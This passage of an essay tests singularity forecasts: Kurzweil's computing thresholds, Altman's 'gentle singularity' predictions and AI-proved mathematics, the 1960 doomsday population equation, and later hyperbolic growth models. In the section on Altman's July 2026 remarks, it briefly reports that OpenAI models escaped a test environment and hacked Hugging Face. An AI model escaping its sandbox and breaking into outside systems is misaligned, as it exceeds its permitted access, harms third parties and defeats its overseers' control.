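| Factor of 100 | 6.6 years | 8.9 years | 66 years |
| Factor of 1,000 | 10 years | 13 years | 100 years |

Kurzweil has a level of this kind. He estimates how much computing it would take to reproduce the functions of every region of the human brain, and reports that four different methods give between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He uses the top figure to be cautious. The range is a factor of 100, so at one doubling a year it changes the date of the crossing by less than seven years. Whatever the brain's computing needs really are, they were the same in 1800. Someone in 1800 who could do one calculation a second by hand would have been 53 doublings short of Kurzweil's level. That person could have drawn the same curve as Kurzweil, but couldn't honestly have put the crossing in 1800.

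Kelly shows that the shape of an exponential curve can't single out a special date, but a date on the curve could still be special for another reason. In a 2026 reply to a reader, Kelly admitted that he had conflated an exponential explosion with a phase transition, such as water freezing.

Crossing a level may still matter less than people expected. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that supercomputers would have the hardware to emulate human intelligence by the end of that decade. Japan's K computer passed his figure of 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2011, about a year late. This was the level he could measure best, but crossing it did not give anyone a machine with human intelligence. That doesn't refute Kurzweil, who had said that the figure covered only hardware and that the software would take until the mid-2020s.

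The curve also has to keep rising until it reaches the level. Kurzweil accepts that every exponential eventually flattens into an S-curve, but expects computing to do so only long after the singularity. Modis (2012) argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that the ceiling is close. He looked at American oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a chip, and marked where an observer might have placed the knee in each curve. The knees fell between 7 and 13 percent of the ceiling. If technology is at its knee, then it can grow only by another factor of 7 to 14.

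Modis's own finding that the location of a knee depends on the observer weakens this argument. In his earlier review, he placed the start of the population explosion either around 1950, at 28 percent of the ceiling, or in the seventeenth century, at 8 percent. He also wrote there that any trend at its knee has less than a factor of 100 left to grow. Kurzweil had placed information technology at its knee in 2005, and the 11,200-fold rise in the computing a dollar buys far exceeds Modis's limit. Growth in computing will presumably level off some day, but the knee can't be used to predict when.

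### What survives a change of scale

The vertical scale of a graph can change in two ways. Changing the units, say from centimetres to inches, multiplies every value by the same number, which is enough to move the knee. The spacing can also change, as on a logarithmic axis, where an exponential becomes a straight line and shows no acceleration.

Often no scale is more natural than another, so a logarithmic axis isn't necessarily a trick. Ed Felten's second post on the singularity, also for Princeton CITP, gives the example of chess programs. Players measure skill in Elo points, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 percent of the time. The best programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. Felten takes this as a sign of diminishing returns, which might also apply to machines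 that design other machines.

But Elo points are logarithmic. A 100-point lead gives a 64 percent chance of winning, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. If we plot the odds that each year's best program would beat a fixed opponent from the 1980s, the straight line becomes an exponential curve. The programs and the games are the same, so whether chess progress "accelerated" depends on which measure we choose.

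A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997. Kurzweil says this was five years after Garry Kasparov scorned the state of computer chess. The date of a threshold crossing like this one is the same on any scale that preserves the order of the values, as long as we convert the threshold to that scale too.

Jumps also remain when the graph's scale changes. Getting into the bath raised the water as much as ten minutes of running the tap, and that comparison doesn't depend on the units used for height. Kinks can become easier to see on a logarithmic graph. Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* points out that when growth switches from one exponential to a faster one, a logarithmic graph shows two straight lines joined by a curve, whereas both stretches seem to shoot upwards on an ordinary graph.

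We can check this with a little calculus. Let *x* be the original quantity and *y* = φ(*x*) the height at which we now plot it, where φ is any smooth function that always increases. The new slope is

dy/dt = φ′(x) · dx/dt.

At a sharp kink, dx/dt changes suddenly while φ′(x) does not, so the new slope has to change suddenly as well. Acceleration is the rate at which the slope changes:

d²y/dt² = φ′(x) · d²x/dt² + φ″(x) · (dx/dt)².

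The last term depends on the scale we chose and can cancel the other. For an exponential plotted on a logarithmic axis, the two terms are k² and −k², which add up to zero. A kink that takes decades is less robust than a sharp one because a suitable scale can smooth it away.

### The event horizon

Kurzweil also argued that Kelly had misunderstood the metaphor behind "singularity", which in Kurzweil's view refers to the event horizon around a black hole, not a point where something becomes infinite. People outside a black hole can't easily see past its horizon, but they can reason about what lies beyond it, and he thinks the same is true of the singularity.

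In general relativity, the event horizon is the boundary from inside which nothing, including light, can get back out. For a black hole that isn't spinning, its radius depends only on the mass, at about three kilometres for each mass of the Sun. Yet there is no wall or surface there. Someone falling into a very large black hole need notice nothing at the moment of crossing, because the forces that would eventually tear them apart are still weak. (Kurzweil writes as if matter were extremely dense at the horizon, but the space there can be empty.)

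This is a good model of how a gradual process can pass a definite point. The fall is smooth and the traveller feels no jolt, but a physicist could calculate beforehand exactly where the boundary is. Kelly doubted that people would notice a transition from the inside, but that wouldn't matter here because the boundary can be located without the traveller noticing it.

The comparison would help Kurzweil more if his singularity had a counterpart to a black hole's mass, which a formula uses to give the event horizon's location. The description "difficult to see past" doesn't give a location, because difficulty comes in degrees. In that respect his horizon is more like the one at sea, which is about five kilometres away for someone standing on a beach and moves back as they sail towards it. Kelly called the singularity a "traveling mirage", which fits the sea horizon but not a black hole.

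By 2024 Kurzweil was explaining the word "singularity" by comparing it to the infinitely dense point at a black hole's centre, the picture he had told Kelly to drop. He still says he does not mean an actual infinity, and uses the metaphor to express that we cannot comprehend such a radical change.

### Kurzweil's definition and the four questions

1. Which past period fails to qualify? Kurzweil calls the singularity a "future period" of irreversible change, which excludes the whole of the past, but only by decree. A Londoner in 1750 could have used the same definition word for word, and the railways and factories of the next century would arguably have met it. His dated claims exclude much more. No machine in 1850 could hold a conversation, and nobody's mind was a million times more powerful than it had been a generation earlier.

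2. What future observation would count against it? For the curve alone, very little would, short of progress stopping. The claims with dates are much riskier. Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and he has a bet on it with Mitch Kapor. Few experts agreed with him for most of that time. A 2018 survey that he cites put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060. By May 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus had come round to 2029, and later some of their estimates were as early as 2026. As of October 2026 he has a little over three years left. If no machine has passed by the end of 2029, he will have been wrong.

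Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity is too far off to check, but some of the steps he predicted towards it can be checked now. In 2005 he wrote that the power of information technology was doubling about every year. At that rate, it would have grown about 262,000-fold in eighteen years. His figure for the growth in computing per dollar, 11,200-fold, implies a doubling roughly every sixteen months, which is the rate he now gives. In 2006 he expected researchers to work out the operating principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years. Neuroscientists are still a long way from doing so, although he had offered this as proof that the software was possible, not as the only way to develop it.

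3. Did he fix the measure and the level in advance? For 2029, he largely did. Alan Turing never specified exactly how people should run his test, so Kurzweil and Kapor wrote their own rules, which Kurzweil describes as much harder than other versions. The level for 2045 is looser. Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, reporting on a 2011 conference, gives it as computer intelligence a billion times greater than that of all humanity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as saying that we will multiply our own effective intelligence a billionfold. In his 2024 book, we extend our minds "many millions-fold". If that means ten million, it is a hundredth of a billion, and the difference is worth about nine years of growth at his current rate. The date has stayed at 2045 throughout.

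Loosely defined levels also make a forecaster's predictions hard to grade. In 2010 Kurzweil rated his own past predictions as 86 percent accurate, but *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that some independent estimates were much lower.

4. Does the verdict survive a change of scale? The knee and the "nearly vertical phase" of growth don't, for the reasons Kelly and Modis gave. A passed Turing test does, because it happens on the same day whatever anyone plots. The millionfold increase is harder to place. In computing power it has a clear meaning, and the date of the crossing would be the same on any axis. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and in chess, a millionfold improvement in the odds against a given opponent is the same thing as a gain of 2,400 Elo points. Until Kurzweil says what will be a million times larger, two people could look at the same machines in 2045 and disagree about whether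 he was right.

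## Sam Altman's gradual singularity

Kurzweil puts the singularity in 2045, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, thinks it has already begun. His June 2025 blog essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, describes progress as an exponential that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". Kelly had used the same picture to argue that the singularity is meaningless, whereas Altman uses it to reassure people that they have coped so far and can expect to go on coping.

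His opening line sounds much less gradual: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." AI researchers generally use "takeoff" for the period when machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

### A horizon on a smooth curve

The two claims are compatible, since even a smooth fall into a black hole crosses a definite horizon. But Altman doesn't say what the boundary was or when we crossed it.

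He might mean that nobody can now stop the development of superintelligence. That would be a substantial claim, and a long international halt would refute it. His later remarks fit it only loosely. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* quotes him in July 2026 as calling this a decisive period in which "the curve can go one way or another". (He was contrasting AI authoritarianism with liberty, so perhaps only the kind of future superintelligence brings is undecided.) Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September he said safety must determine how fast OpenAI moves. That implies some control over the pace, although one company slowing down wouldn't stop the others.

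Near the end of the essay, Altman writes that "most of the path in front of us is now lit", and he makes forecasts for the next ten years. This counts against reading his singularity as a limit on what people can foresee, which is what Vinge meant by the word.

The most interesting possibility is that the rate of progress is about to change. Altman writes that if AI lets researchers do a decade's work in a year, the rate of progress "will obviously be quite different". Progress would be ten times faster, so a quantity that had been doubling every year would double about every five weeks. A sudden change would put a kink in the curve, while a gradual one would leave the curve smooth but no longer exponential. Either way, the change would be the important event, and the phrase "one smooth curve" doesn't describe it.

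### What someone could have written in 1900

One way to test a sentence in the essay for content is to change its nouns and ask whether the new sentence would have been true in 1900 or 1995. If it would, the original doesn't show what is special about the present.

Altman writes that "this is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the minimum that everyone expects. The telephone was going through the same change in 1900, and so was email in 1995. He also expects many more people to create software and art, while experts who embrace the new tools stay well ahead of novices. A professional photographer could have made the same prediction about pictures in 1900, when Kodak started selling the Brownie, a one-dollar camera.

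Altman uses the phrase "larval version of recursive self-improvement" to mean that existing tools help people build better AI. People have long used tools to build better tools. Toolmakers in 1900 used lathes to make better lathes, and engineers in 1995 designed computer chips with software that ran on earlier chips.

Altman says that the 2030s may not be wildly different in the most important ways, because people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a detailed criticism of Altman's essay, that people did all of this in 1000 BCE, so Altman is in effect predicting that humans will be alive. In the next paragraph, Altman says that the 2030s will probably be wildly different from any earlier time in other very important ways. Almost any decade would fit at least one of these two statements.

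The test can mislead if we check only whether someone could have written the sentence earlier. If we replace "intelligence" with "electricity" in "Intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp", we get a famous prediction that Lewis Strauss, chair of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made in 1954. Electricity did not become too cheap to meter, which shows that a familiar sentence can still make a claim that could prove false.

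Altman says the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, and he expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy enough electricity for roughly 20,000 queries. Nobody could have made this claim in 1995, and people can compare it with what companies charge.

### The dated predictions

Altman's wording becomes more cautious over the first three years, then more confident again for the 2030s.

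| Date | What Altman expects | How firmly he puts it | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | "agents that can do real cognitive work" | "has seen" | True on an ordinary reading |
| 2026 | "systems that can figure out novel insights" | "will likely see" | True since May, if the level is modest |
| 2027 | "robots that can do tasks in the real world" | "may see" | Not yet due |
| 2030 | One person gets much more done than in 2020 | "will be a striking change" | Not yet due |
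| 2030s | Intelligence and energy become "wildly abundant" | "are going to" | Not yet due |

The first entry is barely a forecast, since Altman wrote it halfway through 2025. An agent is a system that works through a task in many steps. Even two critics, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, accepted in July 2026 that AI outperformed nearly all of us at writing code, though that is weaker evidence about what agents could do a year earlier.

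The robot prediction could hardly turn out false. Altman wrote "may", so he wouldn't be wrong if no such robots arrived in 2027. If any task counts, the prediction came true long ago, since General Motors put an industrial robot to work in 1961. Mowshowitz complained that both "tasks in the real world" and "novel insights" could mean many things. The Indian Express article reports a much bolder prediction than Altman made, that such robots will be commonplace by 2027.

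The prediction about novel insights has the most evidence behind it, although an early claim of success was wrong. In October 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing work that Bloom had missed.

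Seven months later, Bloom was one of nine mathematicians who checked a result that really was new. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitable square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough.

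An internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing larger and larger arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, for one fixed ε. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler proof, with an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With an ε that small, n needs about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the formula guarantees even twice as many pairs as points, but any fixed ε above zero refutes the conjecture.

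Alon and colleagues trace most of the ingredients to earlier number theory. The grid comes from one simple number system, and a new step in the model's argument was to use an endless sequence of increasingly complicated ones. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, wrote that he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a human had submitted it. This seems enough to call the result a novel insight, even though the model combined known ideas, as human mathematicians usually do.

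### What the October manuscripts add

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings.

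OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 others.

About 42 percent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A successful check is very good evidence for the theorem as written in the code, but it doesn't show that the written paper is right.

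In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with a small example. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. When they asked the chatbot to put the argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the code passed.

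Bastounis and colleagues found a more technical mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean version needs five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but say mathematicians still have to review the written proof.

Computers have checked the theorems behind fewer than half of the main October results, and most of the rest still depend on human review. Infobae reports that the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of them to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious.

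Who had the ideas is a separate question. OpenAI says that nearly every October paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. The same caution applies to the unit distance proof, because the nine mathematicians could check the argument but not how the model came up with it. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the Navier–Stokes paper as the joint output of mathematicians and AI models. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, accuse OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies.

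The May result was enough to satisfy Altman's prediction, even without the October papers. A bigger problem is that "novel insights" is such a low bar. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP solved the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. If that counts, such systems arrived thirty years before Altman predicted. He could reasonably reply that EQP only searched through equations, while the 2026 model was a general-purpose one, but he didn't make that distinction in the essay.

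### The announcement of July 2026

"We're now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on the podcast *Relentless* on 25 July 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) notes that days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about the hack and other recent advances.

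Altman's quoted remarks don't define the singularity, so reporters supplied their own definitions. ABC News explained it as the point at which technology can improve itself. In the Fortune article *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explained it as AI surpassing humans. Either could be true without the other. This is an example of Sartori's conceptual stretching, because readers hear a dramatic claim that Altman hasn't committed himself to.

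Quiroz-Gutierrez also notes that on Altman's view, people could treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Musk, for example, saw the hack as a sign of the singularity. But if the models had stayed inside the test environment and scored well, that would also have counted as progress along the curve. An uneventful July would have fit Altman's view too, since daily life still seems normal during a gradual singularity.

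Other executives have described the same technology differently. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity was in the foothills of the singularity, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed such talk as made up, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*. We can't tell from these labels alone whether the three men disagree about any fact.

### Holding the word to Vinge's definition

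Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, reply that the word has a precise meaning, which Vinge gave it in 1993. On their reading, machine intelligence has to exceed human intelligence and improve itself over and over again, so quickly that humans can no longer predict or control what happens. They argue that OpenAI's systems do neither. This is a better way to argue, because a fixed definition gives both sides something to check. (It is narrower than Vinge's, though, since he also allowed for routes other than AI.)

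Their reasons are less convincing than their method. They point out that a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, stay frozen while people use it, so breaking into Hugging Face did not change the model that did it. But Good's intelligence explosion requires only a machine that can design a better successor, not one that changes itself as it runs.

They also say that people start every round of training or engineering. This matters more, but someone has to start a chain reaction too. The amount of human work each round needs is a better measure, and it could shrink gradually.

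They also say that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, so the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute". If so, they can't also report that machines have failed to exceed human intelligence, because that condition would be undefined and no future machine could meet it either.

Good's definition avoids this, because his ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at *every* intellectual activity. We can check that without an overall scale, since one clear failure shows that a machine hasn't got there. Riemer and Peter say that today's AI is hopeless at some tasks that any child can do. If any of those tasks is intellectual, they are right that today's AI hasn't reached Good's threshold, and they didn't need their argument about ladders to show it.

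### How a large change feels

The best defence of Altman is that he may be right about how a huge change feels to people living through it. English speakers have always been able to talk to their grandparents, yet few people today can read *Beowulf* without a translation. The language changed that much without a sudden break in any year, so anyone waiting for one would have missed the change. People who expect the singularity to feel like an explosion might miss it in the same way.

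Altman asks readers to remember how "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded in 2020, and to compare that with what the five years were like. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, James Pethokoukis has some sympathy for the "gentle" thesis because important technologies have usually taken a long time to get from the laboratory to higher productivity. He also thinks Altman's essay is partly an attempt to calm people.

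But feeling normal can't show that a large change is happening, because people would also have felt normal in a century when little changed. We can show that English has changed a lot by giving a modern reader *Beowulf* in the original. Altman needs a similar test for a gradual singularity.

Mowshowitz doubts that the calm will last. He argues that building superintelligence would make the world strange, but being close to building it wouldn't. The calm so far is therefore weak evidence about what comes next, as the first twenty years in the table of growth curves were about year 80. He also objects to Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything, saying that they can't adapt to something that kills them or compete with something sufficiently more capable than they are.

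This objection makes sense only because the word "gentle" in Altman's title rules something out, so it is more informative than "singularity". Altman expects that living through the singularity will probably "feel impressive but manageable". A catastrophe, or mass unemployment without relief, would show that he was wrong.

### The label and the predictions under the four questions

1. Which past period fails to qualify? Looking back in July 2026, Altman said that ten years earlier the singularity had been "a far off dream at best", so for him 2016 doesn't qualify. The smooth curve covers 2016 as well as 2026, however, and he gives no other criterion that separates them. The dated predictions do better, since no machine in 1900 wrote software or proved theorems, although EQP and the factory robots show how loosely he worded two of them.

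2. What future observation would count against it? For the label, a long halt in AI progress might, but Altman hasn't said so, and both dramatic and uneventful months seem to fit. Pethokoukis quotes the AI commentator Ethan Mollick, who credited Altman and a rival executive with "very testable predictions". That is fair for 2026. A year without any new result from an AI system would have counted against Altman, though "likely" left him some room. It is less fair for 2027, because of "may".

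3. Did he fix the measure and the level in advance? For the label, he fixed neither. For the predictions, he fixed the years and published the wording before the results came in, which is to his credit. He left the levels open, so people can still argue about what counts as an insight or a task.

4. Does the verdict survive a change of scale? A curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind becomes a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and Altman offers no other way to locate the start of the singularity. The unit distance result appeared on 20 May 2026 whatever the axis, and a robot that does some specified job in 2027 will have a date too.

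## A singularity with a date: 13 November 2026

Altman doesn't say when his gradual singularity began, but von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), at the University of Illinois, gave an exact date for theirs. In *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, they calculated that the human population would go to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Their formula describes population growth rather than machines, but it has a pole in the strict mathematical sense.

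### The doomsday equation

Most animal populations grow more slowly as they get crowded. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so each extra fly lowers the growth rate and the population follows a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different because they can communicate. By forming coalitions and sharing what they learn, people could become almost a single player in a game against nature, and a larger population could then live better and grow faster.

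They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population *N*, which gives the hyperbolic equation dN/dt = cN^(1+a), where *c* and *a* are positive constants. Its solution is

N = K / (T − t)^(1/a),

where *T* is the date of the pole and *K* is another constant. To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy one another. The best fit was

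N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

and the estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7 percent. The pole falls 87 percent of the way through 2026, or in mid-November. The paper gives the date as accurate to within 5.5 years either way, so naming a particular Friday the 13th was a joke.

Since the exponent is close to 1, the population doubles each time the remaining years halve. (The paper gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the remaining time, but its formula gives just over half.) The growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, or about 1.5 percent a year in 1960. Anyone who measured a rate of 1.5 percent on this hyperbola could therefore work out that 66 years remained. This wouldn't work on an exponential, because its growth rate is the same at every point.

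The paper also claims that, with the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It doesn't show the calculations, but this is the right kind of answer to Kelly's objection, because the predicted date would have stayed roughly the same for a thousand years instead of depending on when the chart is drawn, as Kelly's singularity does.

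### The formula and the actual population

We can check the formula against later UN estimates, which are for the middle of each year. In mid-1960, 13 November 2026 was 66.37 years away. Raising 66.37 to the power 0.99 gives 63.6, and dividing 179 billion by 63.6 gives a population of 2.8 billion.

| Middle of | Years left | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.4 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
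| 1980 | 46.4 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 2000 | 26.4 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 6.4 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2026 | 0.4 | 480 billion | 8.3 billion |

The date has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. The formula gives that number for 2004. Even if we move the pole to May 2032, the latest date within the stated margin of error, and keep the other constants, the formula gives more than 30 billion people for November 2026.

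Sources disagree about when the population fell behind the curve. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates this to around 1993, and the constants in the paper give the same date. Andrey Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025) dates it to the early 1970s. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) says the growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968.

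These dates are compatible. By 1970 the real population was about 12 percent above the formula's prediction. In the 1980s it grew by about 1.8 percent a year, while the formula predicted 2.4 percent, so the lead gradually disappeared. Until then, a reader comparing only the totals would have thought the forecast too low. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 *Science* article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

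Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Women had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s. One explanation is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. Von Foerster and his colleagues had assumed a feedback loop in which greater prosperity would keep producing more people, but prosperity stopped having that effect.

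They also wrote that stopping population growth would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, with families of just over two children. According to IBTimes UK, the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The population is still growing, partly because people live longer.

### What failed and what didn't

The paper's subtitle predicts an infinite population only if the number of people keeps growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia". Growth didn't continue that way, so a head count in 2026 can't refute the subtitle. The subtitle becomes a forecast only when someone adds that the condition will hold.

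"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" comes close to adding it. The paper claims to predict doomsday to within about ten years and expresses confidence that technology will keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations. It says our great-great-grandchildren will not starve: "They will be squeezed to death." But it also proposes a "peoplo-stat", a way of controlling births, which makes sense only if people can keep the population from following the curve. The paper is partly a forecast and partly a warning, and the forecast's failure doesn't show that the warning was mistaken.

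The extrapolation failed, but the curve still fits the years before 1958 as well as it ever did. The weakness of that fit is the old data. Roodman quotes the compilers of one widely used set of historical populations, who admitted that their early figures were hypothetical but said they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The curve also breaks down if we follow it far enough back, because it reaches a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

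Defining a singularity by a pole also still makes sense. A pole gives a date and a path towards it, and people can check the path long before the date. The figures for 2000 already showed that this forecast for 2026 was failing.

Testing a definition that requires the population to become infinite is rather useless, because we already know the definition will fail. A claim that the population will stay close to the hyperbola until a stated year is informative, because it could be true. For the year 2000, it turned out to be false.

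### Hyperbolas after von Foerster

The economist Michael Kremer gave the feedback a firmer basis in 1993 by combining two older ideas, that people have more children when there is more to eat and that a larger population makes more discoveries. If extra output always goes into supporting more people, the hyperbolic equation follows. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that Kremer used population estimates going back a million years. For data up to 1960, Kremer found an *a* of 1.22, compared with about 1.01 in the doomsday paper.

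Roodman modelled the value of everything the world produced from 10,000 BC to 2019. He thought output was a better guide than population to how much a society can innovate, and output growth slowed less than population growth when birth rates fell. His estimate of *a* was 0.55, which still implies hyperbolic growth.

One of his examples shows why growth can speed up. Suppose output is technology multiplied by the other inputs, such as labour and machinery, and both start at 1. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double both, so output rises from 1 to 2 × 2 = 4. They then have four times as much to reinvest, so in the next generation each gains 4 instead of 1 and rises from 2 to 6. Output reaches 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first generation.

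Roodman also allowed for random shocks, such as plagues. He had hoped this would make infinite output merely possible, but his model gives only about a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that output never becomes infinite. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The 1 in 10⁶⁹ figure assumes that the fitted constants are right and that the world will keep following the equation. The 1960 forecast failed because the world stopped following its equation.

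When Roodman fitted the model only to data before a given year and then looked at the next value, its errors came in runs. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than the model led him to expect, and since 1990 growth has been slower and steadier than it should have been. (Some economists prefer to describe history as a series of separate growth modes, not one hyperbola.)

We can usefully check Roodman's fitted line before 2047. It reaches 500 trillion dollars in 2037, up from about 74 trillion in 2019. Output would have to grow by more than 10 percent a year on average to get there, so ordinary growth of 3 percent would leave it far below the line.

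Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He points out that people need time to adopt new inventions and growth can exhaust natural resources. When he added resources to a version of the model, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the human economy is unstable and might "spike or plunge", or do some of both. This conclusion is more believable than an infinite economy, but it rules out much less. Long steady growth would count against it, but he also says the present steadiness might be only a century-long pause, so it is hard to know how long to wait.

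### Kurzweil's milestones as a hyperbola

Korotayev, following the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, turned the gaps between milestones in Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart into rates, so that a gap of fifty years becomes a fiftieth of a milestone per year. For the version of the chart whose dates came from Modis, the best fit was

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003.

Panov had compiled a separate list of milestones, using none of Modis's sources. The formula fitted to his list is 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01. Each formula accounts for about 99.9 percent of the variation in its data, whereas an exponential fitted to the Modis list accounts for only 28 percent. Korotayev concludes that Kurzweil was wrong to call this acceleration exponential and never noticed that his own chart has a real pole.

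The shape of the curve is fairly convincing, but the dates aren't. A scholar in 1800 could have listed events from 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years earlier. The gap after each event is half the time from that event to 1800, so the rate of events is exactly 2 / (1800 − t), which is almost Korotayev's formula with the pole moved to 1800. In any century, people who remember recent events in more detail will tend to make lists like this. Modis and Panov made theirs in the early 2000s, and their poles fall about 25 years later.

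The fit over billions of years also barely constrains the exact date, since moving the pole by twenty years makes almost no difference to the older milestones. *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (Korotayev, 2017) gives a "Panov–Diakonov" singularity date of 2004, but no such event happened that year.

Korotayev criticizes how both men chose and dated their milestones, and he doesn't take the close agreement between 2027, 2029 and the doomsday date too seriously. He doesn't expect an explosion. The population stopped following its hyperbola decades before the pole, and he thinks technological and social development has begun to do the same, so he expects the late 2020s to mark a turn towards slower change.

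This is a reasonable lesson to draw from population, but it is difficult to test with milestones, which are much harder to count than people. Taken literally, the 2029 formula predicts between four and five new milestones from 2000 to 2026, each in the same class as the industrial revolution. Enthusiasts and sceptics could easily disagree about whether there have been five or none.

### Five AI trends and one pole

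Cam Pedersen's 2026 blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* repeats the doomsday exercise with AI data, half as a joke. Pedersen collected five series:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge;
- the amount of AI text a dollar buys;
- the time between major model releases;
- the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear in AI systems unexpectedly;
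- the share of code written by the programming assistant Copilot.

For each series, Pedersen tried many possible pole dates *T*, fitted a curve of the form k/(T − t) + c for each date, and compared the fits. Only the series for papers had a best date with worse ones on both sides. That date was a Tuesday in 2034, and Pedersen added a countdown to it, accurate to the millisecond. For the other series, the fit kept improving as the pole moved further away, so the best date was the latest one tested.

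A best date at the edge of the search range is not evidence of a pole. A hyperbola with a very distant pole is almost a straight line over the few years of data, so if the data lie on a straight line or bend downwards, a later pole always fits better. The best date would then be the last year searched, whether that was 2050 or 2100.

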